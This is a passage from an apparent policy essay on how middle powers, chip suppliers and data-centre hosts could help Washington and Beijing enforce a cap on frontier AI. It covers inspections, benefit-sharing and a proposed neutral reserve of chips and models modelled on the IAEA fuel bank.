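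The threat would work best against dangerous products. A company could develop superintelligence or automate its research without selling the result. To punish the company, the coalition would have to block its ordinary products, and the coalition's own hospitals and businesses would lose them. Of the five countries LaForge and Orr name outside the EU, only South Africa was among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call.

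Chip supply gives some states more direct leverage. Winter-Levy thinks control of such a chokepoint is useful in almost every future, and most useful if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. Washington would then have the strongest reason to restrict access. An embargo on new chips and machines would also limit training. But the leaders could keep using the chips they had, and Washington could retaliate by withholding military protection or the American parts and software that the suppliers need.

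Under a riskier plan, European states would form a coalition, open to anyone, to seek joint control of frontier computing. They would announce early which AI projects they would regard as a threat to their survival, in the hope that voters and officials in Washington and Beijing would then prefer a deal. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, so there would be some reason to take the warning seriously. The plan would also bring the dangers of deterrence by sabotage, with more governments that might misjudge a rival's data centre.

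Gideon Rachman warns in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Washington can easily split a coalition of dependent states by offering one member better access if it leaves. A joint demand would be more believable if the members first agreed to share chips and models with any member Washington cut off.

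So far they have asked for much less. The leaders behind the November 9 Paris Call want AI that is safe and "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

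### The price of joining

If Washington and Beijing wanted a lasting cap, they would need other states' help and would have to offer something for it.

| States | What they could bring | What they might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| US allies | Testing institutes, intelligence, diplomatic support | Reliable access to permitted models; protection if China catches up |
| Data-centre hosts | Records of chips and power use; sites for monitored computing | Easier chip licences; a share of the computing power |
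| Makers of chips and equipment | Sales records; control over new supply | Payment for lost orders; defence commitments |
| Large developing countries | Legitimacy and support at the UN | Training, aid, technology and a vote on the rules |
| Buyers from both sides | Neutral sites and inspectors | Freedom to go on buying from both |

Countries that host data centres already collect some of the information inspectors would need. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A government might find neutral inspectors less threatening than a rival's, especially if they reported only whether a site was complying. But neutral inspectors can also deadlock. After the Korean War, inspectors from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia were supposed to check that neither side brought in more weapons. The two sides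 soon accused each other of obstruction, and the American-led command ended the inspections in the South in 1956.

Sharing the benefits of AI is harder than sharing inspections. Pakistan's UN ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that all states have a right to use technology peacefully and that security measures must not block their access (*Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, "Pakistan's UN envoy Shah opposes the use of AI in nuclear command"). He was claiming for AI the kind of right that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members over civil nuclear technology, though Pakistan never joined the treaty.

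Like the nuclear bargain, an AI bargain would risk spreading technology that could be used for weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. A model given to a country for medical research could also help someone there design a weapon. The leading states could reduce that risk by keeping the weights and selling access over the internet, but they could then switch the model off, as Washington did in June.

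Nuclear diplomats partly solved the same problem for reactor fuel. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member that loses its normal supply through no fault of its own. Governments could set up a similar reserve of chips and permitted models in a neutral country, under joint control, with filters and customer checks. No single government could then cut off a member that kept the cap. American companies would be reluctant to hand over the weights of their best models, so the reserve might have to begin with open models, which would be enough for many hospitals and schools.
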